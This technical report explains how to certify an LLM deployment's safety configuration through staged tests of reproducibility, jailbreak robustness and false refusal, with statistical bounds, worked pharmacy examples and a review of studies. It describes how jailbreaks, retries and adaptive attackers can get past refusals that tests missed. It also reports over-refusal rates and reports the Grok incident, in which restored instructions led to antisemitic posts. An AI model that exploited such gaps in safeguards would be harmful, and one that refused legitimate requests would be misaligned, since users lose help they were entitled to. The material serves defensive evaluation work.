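# Certifying AI safety configurations with staged tests of reproducibility, adversarial robustness and false refusal

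## What a safety configuration is and what the three tests ask

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a request, or prompt. An organisation that deploys one, say as a customer-service chatbot or an assistant for its own staff, normally wants the system to answer most requests and decline a few, such as a request for help with a poisoning. The model's training partly determines which requests the system declines, and the operator's choices around the model determine the rest. These choices make up a safety configuration, which is the fixed combination of model version, system prompt, filters, thresholds, sampling settings and serving stack that determines what a system refuses.

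Certifying a configuration means testing it against pass marks set in advance and recording which ones it met. A staged version would use three tests in a row to check whether the configuration behaves the same way each time, whether it withstands deliberate attack, and whether it still answers legitimate questions. Each test is a gate that the configuration must pass before moving on to the next test or to release. No established scheme appears to require all three gates, so the case for combining them has to draw on separate literatures.

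### The parts of a configuration

The model version is the exact release of the trained network. Releases from the same maker can differ a good deal in how often they refuse harmful requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) tested four small models on the same 876 harmful requests. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B refused in 81.3% of its responses and the newer Qwen 3 8B in 92.5%, so a test result for the older release is weak evidence about the newer one.

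The system prompt is a block of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, kept the users' requests fixed and changed only the system prompt. All 13 models refused more readily when the system prompt prioritized refusing unsafe requests than when it prioritized direct answers, though cost limited the tests of the three frontier models to 28–30 requests each.

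Filters are programs separate from the model, usually classifiers. An input filter scores the request before it reaches the model, and an output filter scores the answer before it reaches the user. The threshold is the score at which the filter acts. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (Cognetti and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares two ways of using one filter, which returns a probability that a text is harmful. The simpler setup blocks every request that scores 0.50 or more. The tiered setup blocks requests that score 0.90 or more and allows those below 0.30. For requests in between, the model writes an answer and the filter scores that answer. The two setups refuse different requests even though they use the same model and filter.

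A filter can act on an exchange without blocking it. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a system in which a high score on a first check, which uses little compute, sends the exchange to a second classifier. In a month-long trial on live traffic with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 5.5% of traffic was sent to the second classifier.

Temperature is the main sampling setting. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each candidate token $i$ it computes a score $z_i$, and the software then draws the next token at random with probability

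$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that only two openings are in play, one that leads into a refusal, with a score of 2, and one that leads into an answer, with a score of 1. At $T = 1$ the refusal comes up 73% of the time and at $T = 0.5$ it comes up 88% of the time. At $T = 0$, by convention, the software skips the draw and takes the top score. So at any temperature above zero the same request can get a refusal on Monday and an answer on Tuesday although nobody has touched the system.

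A prompt flips when its verdict changes between runs. Larsen ran each prompt with five random seeds (the numbers that start the random draw) and counted a partial answer as a separate verdict. For Llama 3.1 8B, 5.1% of prompts flipped at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. There is no random draw at temperature 0, so Larsen attributes those flips to small arithmetic differences in the hardware and noise in the labelling.

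The last part of the configuration is the serving stack, which consists of the hardware, inference software, numerical precision and batching used to run the model. Engineers tune it for speed and cost and mostly check that accuracy holds up, but refusals can weaken even when it does. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which route each token through a few of many subnetworks. A one-line setting speeds up such a model by using only about two thirds of the subnetworks it would normally pick. On Qwen1.5-MoE, this setting raised the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful response from 46.6% to 65.0% under a jailbreak, a prompt that aims to get round a model's refusals. Scores on MMLU, a standard knowledge exam, fell by less than two points. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) found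 a similar effect from compressing the cache that stores intermediate results for text already processed. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, worsened by only 3%.

Only three of the nine models in the SafeStart experiments got significantly worse under that jailbreak, and two became safer. Batching, which means processing several requests together, seems to matter even less. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, reviewed 63 apparent flips by hand and judged only 17 genuine, about 0.16% of the full set. But small differences are hard to get rid of. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports that outputs can diverge depending on whether the server reuses cached work, even with 16-bit model weights and no compression. An operator cannot tell from general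 results whether its own model is one of the fragile ones, and Kadadekar advises testing refusal on the exact stack that will serve users.

### Why the test covers the whole combination

Much of the research on jailbreaks has tested the model alone. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested models with input and output filters and found that nearly every attack technique could be detected by at least one of several filters, though a deployment that runs a single filter does not get the benefit of the others. Testing the model alone can therefore make a deployment look weaker than it is, and the serving-stack results show that it can also make one look stronger.

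The instructions around a model can also fail on their own. In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update, live for 16 hours, had restored outdated instructions, including one to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI as saying the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". If that account is right, testing the model without its instructions would have given the same result before and after the update.

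In *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026), the developer of a product such as a clinical research platform keeps a frozen set of tests and reruns it whenever the model version, the prompt templates or the underlying documents change. The developer then uses the reports to decide whether the new version goes into production.

### The three gates, with an example

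Each gate needs a battery, a set of test prompts or tasks run together under one scoring rule. It also needs a judge, the person, classifier or language model that labels a response as refusal, compliance or harm. Measuring a refusal rate requires a judge, and judges make mistakes. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used a simple program that looks for 14 typical refusal phrases, and it counted a good answer about pineapples joining political parties as a refusal. When one of the team read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful requests, six were safe. Larsen's flip rate for Llama 3.1 8B across all temperatures was 32% with one language model as judge and 27.3% with another.

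In a hypothetical case, a hospital pharmacy wants an assistant that answers staff questions about doses, interactions and storage. The assistant must not help anyone poison a patient, forge a prescription or steal controlled drugs. The hospital freezes the whole configuration, including the filter thresholds and server settings, and then runs the three staged tests on it.

- Gate 1 tests reproducibility. The hospital runs 200 prompts five times each, some of them legitimate and some not, and the judge labels all 1,000 responses. A prompt counts as flipped if its five verdicts do not all agree. The pass mark allows 2% of prompts to flip, so four.
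- Gate 2 tests adversarial robustness. Testers put 300 prompts to the assistant that try to get a harmful answer out of it. The measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that obtain the forbidden output or action. The pass mark is no harmful answer at all (which is not the same as a true rate of zero).
- Gate 3 tests false refusal, which means declining or blocking a legitimate request. Many papers call it over-refusal. The battery holds 500 legitimate questions, and the pass mark allows 3% refusals, or 15.

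The questions in Gate 3 should include some that sound alarming. A pharmacist advising on an overdose has to ask what quantity of a drug is lethal, and an assistant that refuses because of the word "lethal" is no use to her. Researchers have built public test sets with such questions. XSTest, which several of the studies above use, pairs 250 safe prompts with 200 unsafe ones, and *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) lists a few others.

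### Why no single gate is enough

An assistant that refuses everything passes Gate 1 because its verdict never changes and Gate 2 because it gives no harmful answers, but it fails Gate 3 on all 500 questions. An assistant that answers everything fails only Gate 2. Reproducibility alone does not show which verdict the system reproduces. Google's Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of Larsen's four models, but it also refused the smallest share of harmful requests, 78.5%.

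Gate 1 is still needed because the other two gates run each prompt only once. Suppose ten of the 300 adversarial prompts would each draw a harmful answer one time in five, and the other 290 never would. The assistant would then get through Gate 2 without a single harmful answer about 11% of the time, but anyone who later repeated one of those ten prompts a few times would probably get one. Five runs of any one of those prompts would show a flip about two times in three.

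Real systems fail less crudely than these, and the usual difficulty is that a fix for one gate costs something at another. Cognetti and Krishnamachari measured both sides on 720 harmful and 250 harmless prompts:

| Configuration | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 73.2% | 1.2% |
| Input filter at 0.50 | 2.4% | 10.8% |
| Tiered filter | 5.6% | 4.0% |

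The input filter is worth including if only the middle column matters, but not if only the last one does. None of the three would meet the pharmacy's marks for both Gate 2 and Gate 3. The comparison is rough because most of these harmful requests used no attack, and "answered" means only that the system did not refuse, so some of the answers were harmless.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, gives a way to tell a better system from one that has merely become more cautious. Let $H$ be the share of unsafe requests that a system refuses and $F$ the share of safe requests that it refuses, and let $z$ be the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution. Then

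$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher $d'$ means that refusals separate unsafe from safe requests more cleanly, while a lower $c$ means only that the system refuses more requests of both kinds. When Gupta and Tanwisuth made their system prompts more explicit, average $d'$ barely changed (2.36 for vague prompts, 2.41 for the most explicit), but $c$ fell from 0.506 to 0.363. Between prompts that favoured answering and prompts that favoured refusal, $c$ fell from 0.553 to 0.302. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, the formulas imply that this second drop raises correct refusals from about 74% to 82% and false refusals from about 4% to nearly 7%.

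So a hospital that fails Gate 2 and responds with a stricter system prompt should expect more false refusals at Gate 3. Changing the model may help more, since most of the variation in $d'$ came from the choice of model. False refusals and compliance with unsafe requests can also increase together. At the most severe compression that Xu and colleagues tried, one model, Yi-9B, went from 2.0% false refusals to 85.2%, and it complied with more than half of the unsafe requests it had previously refused.

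### What a certificate states

A certificate is a statement that a named configuration met specified pass marks on named tests, with a stated level of confidence. The pharmacy's certificate would list the model release, the system prompt, both filters and their thresholds, the temperature and the server setup. It would also name the test batteries and the judge, and give the counts, for example three prompts flipped out of 200, no harmful answers in 300 and 11 refusals in 500.

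Calling the assistant safe is a much broader claim. It covers attacks that no tester tried and kinds of harm that no battery contained. A confident answer with a misplaced decimal point could pass all three gates, because they measure what the system refuses, not whether its answers are correct. SC Media describes an AI agent for searching internal documents that passed its vulnerability scan and still returned classified files to people without clearance. The scan had checked for malicious code and leaked passwords, but nobody had tested whether the search enforced access rights.

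A certificate also stops applying when the configuration changes. If the pharmacy raises the model's temperature or loosens a threshold, it is running an untested configuration. Zhou points out that a model provider's update can also alter a product's behaviour with no visible change in the product's own code. If the certificate gave only the assistant's name, the hospital would have no way to notice such changes.

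## What a finite number of passed tests can prove

The pharmacy's certificate recorded no harmful answers in 300 adversarial tests. This doesn't prove that the assistant never gives one, because an assistant that gives a harmful answer in one of every 500 attempts would produce the same record more often than not. Statistical theory gives an upper bound on the true failure rate after a result like this, provided that the tests were independent and came from the same population as the attempts the hospital cares about.

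### The bound after a clean run

Suppose every adversarial attempt has the same probability $p$ of drawing a harmful answer. The chance that $n$ independent attempts all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

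The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. For $n = 300$ the bound is 0.99%, so 300 tests without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1%.

The 95% means that if the hospital applied this rule to many assistants, the bound would be below the true failure rate at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular assistant fails less than 1% of the time, because that chance also depends on how good the assistant seemed before testing.

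Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests, and bounding it at 0.01% takes about 30,000. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) presents aviation as a model for AI certification. In aviation, the acceptable failure probability for a critical function such as flight control is $10^{-9}$ per working hour. Supporting that figure with a clean test record alone would take about three billion hours. Aviation doesn't rely on such a record alone, because DO-178, the software standard that the paper describes, also requires a traceable development process.

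### When some of the tests fail

The clean-run formula is a special case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published in 1934. If $k$ of $n$ tests fail, the upper bound $p_U$ is the failure rate at which $k$ or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, p_U^{\,i}\,(1-p_U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

This is the one-sided version, which suits a pass mark because only a high rate matters. The two-sided version gives a range, with a 2.5% chance of error at each end.

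The pharmacy's third gate allowed 15 refusals in 500 legitimate questions, or 3%. But the two-sided interval around that result runs from 1.7% to 4.9%. An assistant with a true false-refusal rate of 4% would pass this gate about 15% of the time. To establish a rate under 3%, the hospital could accept at most 8 refusals, for which the one-sided bound is 2.9%. (Nine refusals give 3.1%. With the two-sided interval, the most it could accept is 7.)

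The whole of the pharmacy's example certificate looks weaker when it carries its bounds:

| Gate | Result | Observed rate | One-sided 95% upper bound | Most failures that would establish the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reproducibility (mark: 2%) | 3 flips in 200 prompts | 1.5% | 3.8% | 0 |
| 2. Adversarial robustness (mark: none) | 0 harmful answers in 300 | 0% | 1.0% | No finite test establishes zero |
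| 3. False refusal (mark: 3%) | 11 refusals in 500 | 2.2% | 3.6% | 8 |

The assistant met all three marks as the hospital wrote them, but none of the results proves that the true rate is within the mark. The certificate is accurate if it reports counts, such as "11 refusals in 500", but not if somebody rewrites that as "refuses under 3% of legitimate questions". The bounds also depend on the judge's labels being correct, which they sometimes aren't.

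Tightening the pass mark to 8 refusals would make good assistants fail too often. One with a true false-refusal rate of 2%, well within the 3% limit, would get 8 or fewer refusals only about a third of the time. A larger battery would fix this. With 2,000 questions, the hospital could accept 47 refusals and still establish a rate under 3%, and the same assistant would pass about 88% of the time.

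### Why repeats are not fresh tests

Gate 1 ran 200 prompts five times each, which produced 1,000 responses. These amount to fewer than 1,000 independent tests, because an assistant that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again, so the second run adds little information.

Survey statisticians handle this with a correlation $\rho$. It is 0 if two runs of the same prompt are no more alike than runs of two different prompts, and 1 if runs of the same prompt always agree. For $n$ prompts with $m$ runs each, the number of independent tests that would carry the same information is roughly

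$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With $\rho = 0.8$, the 1,000 responses are equivalent to $1000 / 4.2$, or about 238, independent tests. If none of the 1,000 contained a failure, the naive bound would be 0.3% and the corrected one about 1.3%.

Further repeats add little. A hundred runs of each prompt would produce 20,000 responses, equivalent to about 249 independent tests, and at this correlation no number of repeats could raise that above 250. A thousand unrelated prompts, run once each, would count as a thousand tests. Repeats are good for finding flips, but they do little to show that failures are rare across the many things users might type. Gate 1 avoids the counting error because it scores prompts rather than responses.

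A battery with no failures gives no estimate of $\rho$, because harmless responses don't show whether a system's failures cluster on a few prompts or are scattered. The cautious choice is to assume $\rho = 1$ and count each prompt as one test, which gives 200 tests and a bound of 1.5%.

Results from different prompts can also cluster. Suppose the testers built the 300 adversarial prompts in Gate 2 by applying each of 30 techniques to 10 topics. If the results within a technique have a correlation of 0.3, the battery provides about as much information as 81 independent tests, and the bound after a run with no failures rises from 1% to 3.6%. Readers can't make this correction if the certificate gives only the number of prompts.

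### From one attempt to a hundred

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

At $p = 1\%$ and $k = 100$, this probability is 63%. So the pharmacy's clean result in Gate 2 is compatible with an assistant that would give a persistent user something harmful more often than not. To keep the chance over 100 attempts to 5%, the rate per attempt has to be about 0.05%, and establishing a bound that low takes about 5,800 clean tests.

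The formula assumes that attempts are independent, and it can err in either direction when they aren't. Suppose two assistants both have an average failure rate of 1%. The first gives a harmful answer to any adversarial prompt 1% of the time. The second always gives one to 1% of adversarial prompts and never to the rest. An attacker who picks a prompt at random and sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting a harmful answer from the first assistant but only a 1% chance with the second. If he sends 100 different prompts, his chance is 63% with both. The formula therefore gives the worst case for repeating one randomly chosen prompt.

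It is too optimistic when the attacker learns. Someone who reads each refusal and adjusts the next attempt becomes more likely to succeed with each try, and once he finds a prompt that always works, he can post it. Against the second assistant, everyone who copies that prompt succeeds on the first try. The operator can reduce $k$ by suspending accounts after a few blocked requests. A rate measured from single attempts doesn't reflect any of these effects, so a certificate for Gate 2 should record how many attempts the testers had at each target and whether they could adapt.

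### The error of three gates joined together

If each of three gates wrongly passes a configuration that violates its requirement at most 5% of the time, the whole sequence wrongly passes a bad configuration at most 5% of the time, not 15%. A bad configuration is one that violates at least one of the three requirements. To pass the sequence, it must pass the gate for the requirement it violates, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other two gates can only lower that figure. This holds whether or not the gates are independent.

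*PROSAC* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applies the same logic to image classifiers. An attacker who alters an image to fool a classifier can choose settings such as the number of steps, and the operator cannot know which settings he will pick. For each setting, the method calculates a p-value, which measures how surprising so few successful attacks would be if the true success rate were above the limit. It certifies the classifier only if the largest p-value is below the threshold. The experiments used 1,000 images, a limit of 10% on successful attacks and a threshold of 5%. Testing every combination of settings is slow, so a search algorithm looks for the worst one, and the method tightens the threshold in case the search misses it.

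This protection also makes sound configurations more likely to fail. If a sound configuration passes each gate with probability 0.9, and the gates are independent, it passes all three with probability $0.9^3$, about 73%. (If the gates aren't independent, the figure can lie anywhere from 70% to 90%.) For a sound configuration to pass the whole sequence 90% of the time, it would have to pass each independent gate about 96.5% of the time, which generally requires larger test batteries. Feng and colleagues concede that their method limits only wrongful passes and may fail safe models. They consider excess caution acceptable in a first step towards certification, though a hospital that has paid for three rounds of testing may find it less acceptable.

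The 5% figure applies to the decision to pass. If a certificate also gives three upper bounds, each with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of them is wrong can reach 15%. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) certified two error rates at once by splitting a 10% allowance between them, so each bound had 95% confidence and both held together with at least 90%. For the pharmacy to have 95% confidence in all three of its bounds together, each would need about 98.3%, and the bound from 300 clean tests would rise from 1% to about 1.4%.

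Retries do more damage. A sound configuration has a 27% chance of failing, so a developer will naturally want to retry, and a second independent try raises the chance of passing from 73% to 93%. But retries also help a configuration that violates the limit. If it has a 5% chance of passing one run of the sequence, it has a 23% chance of passing at least once in five independent tries. The hospital can prevent this by fixing the number of tries beforehand and dividing the allowed error among them. Allowing a 1% chance of error on each of five tries keeps the total under 5%, but establishing a failure rate below 1% then takes about 460 tests without a failure instead of 300.

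Those figures assume a fresh battery each time. If the developer patches the assistant against the prompts it failed and reruns the same battery, the prompts are no longer a random sample, and a pass may show only that the patch worked on them. Moving the pass mark after the results are in also makes a pass weaker evidence. Wagner tabulated certification results for a grid of error limits but warned that choosing a limit because it certified would void the guarantee.

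### Certificates from sampled prompts

The analysis so far assumes that the battery is a random sample, but many batteries are just lists of prompts that somebody thought of. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language that makes the sampling explicit. The user writes a program that generates random prompts, for instance by walking through a network of related questions to build a multi-turn conversation. Lumos runs the program many times, sends each prompt to the model, has a judge label the responses and computes a confidence interval, usually Clopper–Pearson.

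One example program draws 1,000 samples at 95% confidence. For each sample, it puts a random jailbreak prefix in front of two prompts that differ only in the gender of the person described, and a classifier checks whether the two responses differ in meaning. If the classifier found no difference in any of the 1,000 samples, the one-sided upper bound on the rate of detected differences would be 0.3%.

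Their new experiments were smaller, with 200 samples per scenario, and tested whether models that read images could answer simple questions about simulated driving scenes. Qwen2-VL-7B was asked whether a right turn was possible when the road was clear. It answered correctly 83.2% of the time in good weather (interval 78% to 88%) and 6.0% of the time in heavy rain (interval 3% to 10%). Two hundred samples are plenty to establish a difference that large. The results also show how narrow each certificate is, since the one for good weather would not have predicted the same model's performance in heavy rain.

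The intervals are valid only if the samples are independent and come from the same distribution. According to Chaudhary and colleagues, this means that no tool may carry anything over from one run to the next, so a language model acting as judge has to start a new session each time, and nothing may store responses for reuse. The tools also have to behave the same way throughout the test, which rules out a judge that its provider updates partway through.

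A model's sampling settings also affect the result. In a privacy test, Chaudhary and colleagues measured how often two small models avoided revealing an email address under random adversarial prefixes. When they took one output per prompt at the default settings, the interval was 94% to 99% for both models. They then used a verifier that bounds the probability over all the outputs a model could generate, and for Qwen3 4B the bounds averaged 52% to 76%. By that measure, the model had at least a 24% chance of revealing the address, compared with 1% to 6% in the first test. They attribute the difference to the default settings, which cover only part of what the model could produce. An operator who certifies a model at one sampling setting and deploys it at another could therefore underestimate the risk.

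A sampled certificate describes the average failure rate over the program's distribution of prompts. Suppose the program can generate a million prompts, and 100 of them always produce a harmful answer. The failure rate is 0.01%, and 1,000 random samples would miss all 100 about 90% of the time. The certificate would be correct, but an attacker who knew one of those prompts would succeed every time they used it.

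Someone therefore has to decide which distribution counts. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority should set both the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before any testing, because they argue this is a value judgment with legal consequences. Their statistical tool then estimates whether the system meets the limit by making random changes to an input and estimating how often such a change causes an error. They say the resulting certificate covers random failures, like those aviation engineers deal with, and excludes deliberate attacks. Such a certificate could support a claim about how the pharmacy's assistant copes with ordinary variation in staff questions, but it could not replace Gate 2.

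### Bounds that hold for every prompt

A mathematical proof can cover prompts that nobody sampled. In *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) wanted to guarantee that a specialised chatbot would stay on its subject whatever the user typed. They call a system certified for a forbidden output $y$ if the probability of producing $y$ stays below some small number $\epsilon$ for every possible prompt. A domain certificate guarantees this for each output in a set of forbidden outputs.

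Their algorithm, VALID, uses two models. The main model, $L$, is a capable one that reads the prompt $x$ and proposes an answer $y$. The guide model, $G$, is a small one trained only on text from the permitted subject, and it never sees the prompt. It just calculates how probable the answer would be as a piece of text on that subject. If $N$ is the length of the answer in tokens, the system releases the answer only when

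$$\log_2 \frac{L(y \mid x)}{G(y)} \le kN$$

where $k$ is a threshold that the operator picks. Otherwise the main model proposes another answer, up to $T$ times, and after that the system declines.

The proof is short. On a single try, the probability of releasing $y$ is either zero, because the answer fails the check, or $L(y \mid x)$, which the check has just shown to be at most $2^{kN} G(y)$. With $T$ tries the probability is at most $T$ times as large. The whole system $M$ therefore satisfies

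$$M(y \mid x) \le 2^{kN} \cdot T \cdot G(y) \quad \text{for every prompt } x$$

The prompt does not appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of prompt can raise the bound.

As a made-up example, take an answer of 10 tokens, with $k = 2$ and $T = 1$, and suppose that a jailbreak has led the main model to give each token a probability of 0.1. If the answer is off the subject, the guide model might give each token a probability of 0.01. The bound is then $(4 \times 0.01)^{10}$, or about $10^{-14}$, and the check blocks the answer because 0.1 is above the per-token limit of 0.04. If the answer is on the subject and the guide model gives each token 0.05, the limit is 0.2 and the answer goes through.

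Emde and colleagues tested a medical version with Llama 3 8B as the main model and a guide model of 184 million parameters. The forbidden outputs were answers to non-medical questions, such as questions about geography. Tightening the certificate made the system reject more good answers. On PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research abstracts, the model scored 73.4% without the check, 66.7% at $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$ and 47.7% at $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$. So a proved bound doesn't remove the need for Gate 3, and may make that gate harder to pass.

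The guarantee also bounds the probability of each forbidden output separately. A harmful answer can be worded in a vast number of ways, and the chance of getting any harmful answer is the sum of the chances of each wording. If each of a trillion wordings has a bound of $10^{-10}$, the bounds sum to 100, which is useless as a limit on a probability. Emde and colleagues say they cannot compute the sum in practice because the forbidden set is too large and too hard to describe. They instead certify against a finite dataset of examples, so the proof covers every prompt but only the outputs in that dataset.

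A more basic difficulty for the pharmacy is that VALID separates subjects, and the pharmacy's dangerous answers are on the right subject. An explanation of how to poison a patient with a common drug uses the vocabulary of pharmacology, so a guide model trained on pharmacology might assign it a fairly high probability. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that a guide model may be unable to distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, and that it can accept an answer that makes no sense for the question. For example, a tax chatbot might answer "once a year" when someone asks how often to shower, because that is an acceptable reply about tax returns.

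A Lumos certificate limits the average rate of any failure that the judge can recognise on prompts like those sampled, but an attacker can use other kinds of prompts. VALID's bound on a listed output holds for every prompt, though an attacker can still ask for something harmful that isn't on the list.

### Whether a certificate means security

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that certified robustness does not yet make a model secure. They write mainly about image classifiers, for which a certificate normally gives a distance, and no change to the image smaller than that distance can alter the predicted label.

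Their central objection is that such a certificate does not say whether the label is right. If an attacker has already altered the image, the classifier may give it a wrong label and then certify that small further changes won't alter the wrong label. They give the example of a classifier that returns the same label with the same confidence for every input. It earns a certificate everywhere and is useless. (The assistant that refuses everything gets through Gates 1 and 2 in much the same way.)

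They add that a certificate covers only one way of measuring change. Rotating an image may change it a lot by that measure, though a person would barely notice. Publishing the certificates can also help attackers, because they can skip the changes the certificates cover.

The best reply, which Cullen and colleagues raise themselves, is that partial protection is still useful, because ruling out one family of attacks leaves the attacker with fewer options. They accept this but warn that an operator who hears the word "guarantee" may drop other precautions, and that the overall result could be "security theater". They support this prediction mostly by analogy with privacy guarantees, not with evidence about operators who hold certificates.

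The reply seems right about the mathematics, and the worry about people seems more like a reason to word certificates carefully than to do without them. The central objection is also weaker against the methods above, because VALID limits what the system can output instead of guaranteeing that its output will stay the same, and a sampled attack success rate counts harmful answers directly. The problem of scope still applies in full. Readers could easily take "certified robust" as a promise about techniques that weren't tested, but they are unlikely to read "no harmful answers in 300 prompts built from these 30 techniques" that way.

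### An audit of repeated certification

A 95% guarantee describes what would happen over many repetitions, but certifiers seldom repeat anything. Wagner did, for the task of declining questions that have no proper answer. That task differs from refusing harmful requests, but the statistics are the same.

In one of the two tests, the questions came from Reddit and half of them rested on a false assumption. The system was supposed to answer at most 15% of those. Wagner divided the questions into four parts, using one to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, and another to set its threshold. The third was used to decide whether to issue a certificate, based on a one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound, and the fourth to check the result. Wagner repeated this process with 100 random divisions of the data for each of four small models.

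The process issued a certificate in only 45 to 55 of the 100 divisions, depending on the model. For at most 3.8% of those certificates, the error rate on the final part exceeded the 15% target. The other test used a different dataset and set limits on two kinds of error. The process issued certificates in 18 of 100 divisions in the weakest case and 68 in the strongest, and an error rate exceeded its limit for at most 5.6% of them (one in 18).

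Wrongful passes were therefore about as rare as the theory guarantees. But in the Reddit test, whether a given model got a certificate was something like a coin toss, depending on which questions landed in which part. Qwen2.5 14B, which Wagner ran on a single division, got an unlucky one. It answered 8 of the 77 false-premise questions in the certification part, which put its bound at 18%, so it failed. In the final part it answered only 6.6% of the false-premise questions, well within the target.

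Llama 3.1 8B answered none of its 77 questions, which gave an upper bound of 3.8% on its true rate. It then answered 7 of 91, or 7.7%, on the final part. A true rate of 3.8% would produce seven or more answers about 6% of the time, so this result doesn't prove the bound wrong. But Wagner regards bounds from runs with no failures as fragile and prefers to quote the 15% target, which the system met.

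All 100 divisions in the audit reshuffled the same questions, so they are not independent trials, and the final part was so small that its error rate was noisy too. The audit also provides no evidence about questions from another source. Still, for an operator in the pharmacy's position, a failed gate with a battery of this size is weak evidence that the configuration is bad. The sensible next step is a larger battery of new prompts, with the number of tries fixed beforehand.

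## Repeated-run experiments: does the same configuration behave the same way?

A configuration can refuse a prompt in one run and answer it in the next. The bounds on a failure rate don't account for this variation, because they are calculated as if each test result were final once the judge has labelled it. Gate 1 measures how often the behaviour changes between runs. To design the gate, an operator first has to decide what counts as the same behaviour.

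### Identical text, identical verdicts or identical rates

The strictest claim of reproducibility is that the system returns identical text every time it gets the same prompt. It is easier to show that the system makes the same decision each time, for example that it always refuses a prompt even if the wording of the refusal varies. The weakest claim is that the overall rate stays the same, for example that the system refuses 90% of harmful prompts both this week and next.

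If a configuration produces identical text in every run, a consistent judge will give identical verdicts, and the overall rate will be identical too. But the verdicts can also match when the text differs, and the rate can match when the verdicts differ. In Larsen's experiments at temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave exactly the same text in all five runs for only 17.6% of prompts, yet the verdict changed between runs for only 9.2%. A system that refuses 100 of 200 prompts on Monday and the other 100 on Tuesday has a 50% refusal rate on both days, although every verdict has changed.

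Gate 1 should test verdicts. Requiring identical text would have failed Qwen on more than four fifths of the prompts, mostly for changes in wording that wouldn't matter to a pharmacist. Checking only the rate would miss prompts that sometimes draw a harmful answer, which anyone can exploit by asking again. Larsen found that at least one of 20 runs complied in 454 of 3,504 combinations of prompt and model. For the median combination, an attacker would expect to need two tries. The 454 include some prompts that a model nearly always answers, so the count doesn't only reflect verdicts that change between runs.

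The other two claims are still useful. Comparing text takes little work because it needs no judge, and comparing rates is the natural check when an operator changes one part of the configuration.

### What seeds and temperature do to a verdict

Larsen took the 876 harmful prompts from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and used them as plain requests with no jailbreak attached. Each of the four models, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters, answered every prompt 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, labelled the 70,080 responses as refusal, partial answer or compliance. These are the shares of prompts whose label flipped between seeds at each temperature:

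| Temperature | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 3 8B | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 5.1% | 9.2% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.3 | 9.9% | 12.7% | 15.4% | 17.6% | 13.9% |
| 0.7 | 11.3% | 17.2% | 20.1% | 18.6% | 16.8% |
| 1.0 | 12.6% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 18.4% | 19.4% |

Part of this comes from the scoring. With three labels, a move from a refusal to a partial answer counts as a flip. Across all 20 runs, an average of 24.9% of prompts flipped, but that fell to 17.8% when Larsen counted partial answers as compliance and to 11.4% when he counted them as refusals. The judge also added some noise. For 154 prompts, Qwen 2.5's five responses at temperature 0 were identical, but the judge gave mixed labels on nine of them. The judge ran at its default temperature of 1.0, which probably contributed to the inconsistency.

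The flips are also more common on certain subjects. In an exploratory breakdown by keyword, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable (fewer than 16 of the 20 runs agreed), while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. So a test made up of flagrant requests will make almost any assistant look reproducible. The pharmacy should include requests near the boundary, such as questions about unusually high doses, where the assistant is more likely to flip.

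Most benchmarks run each prompt once. For Llama 3.1 8B, the only model on which Larsen checked this, a single run agreed with the majority verdict of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time. That figure combines runs at four temperatures. When a single run was compared with the majority of five runs at the same temperature, agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. These figures slightly overstate agreement, because the majority includes the single run being compared.

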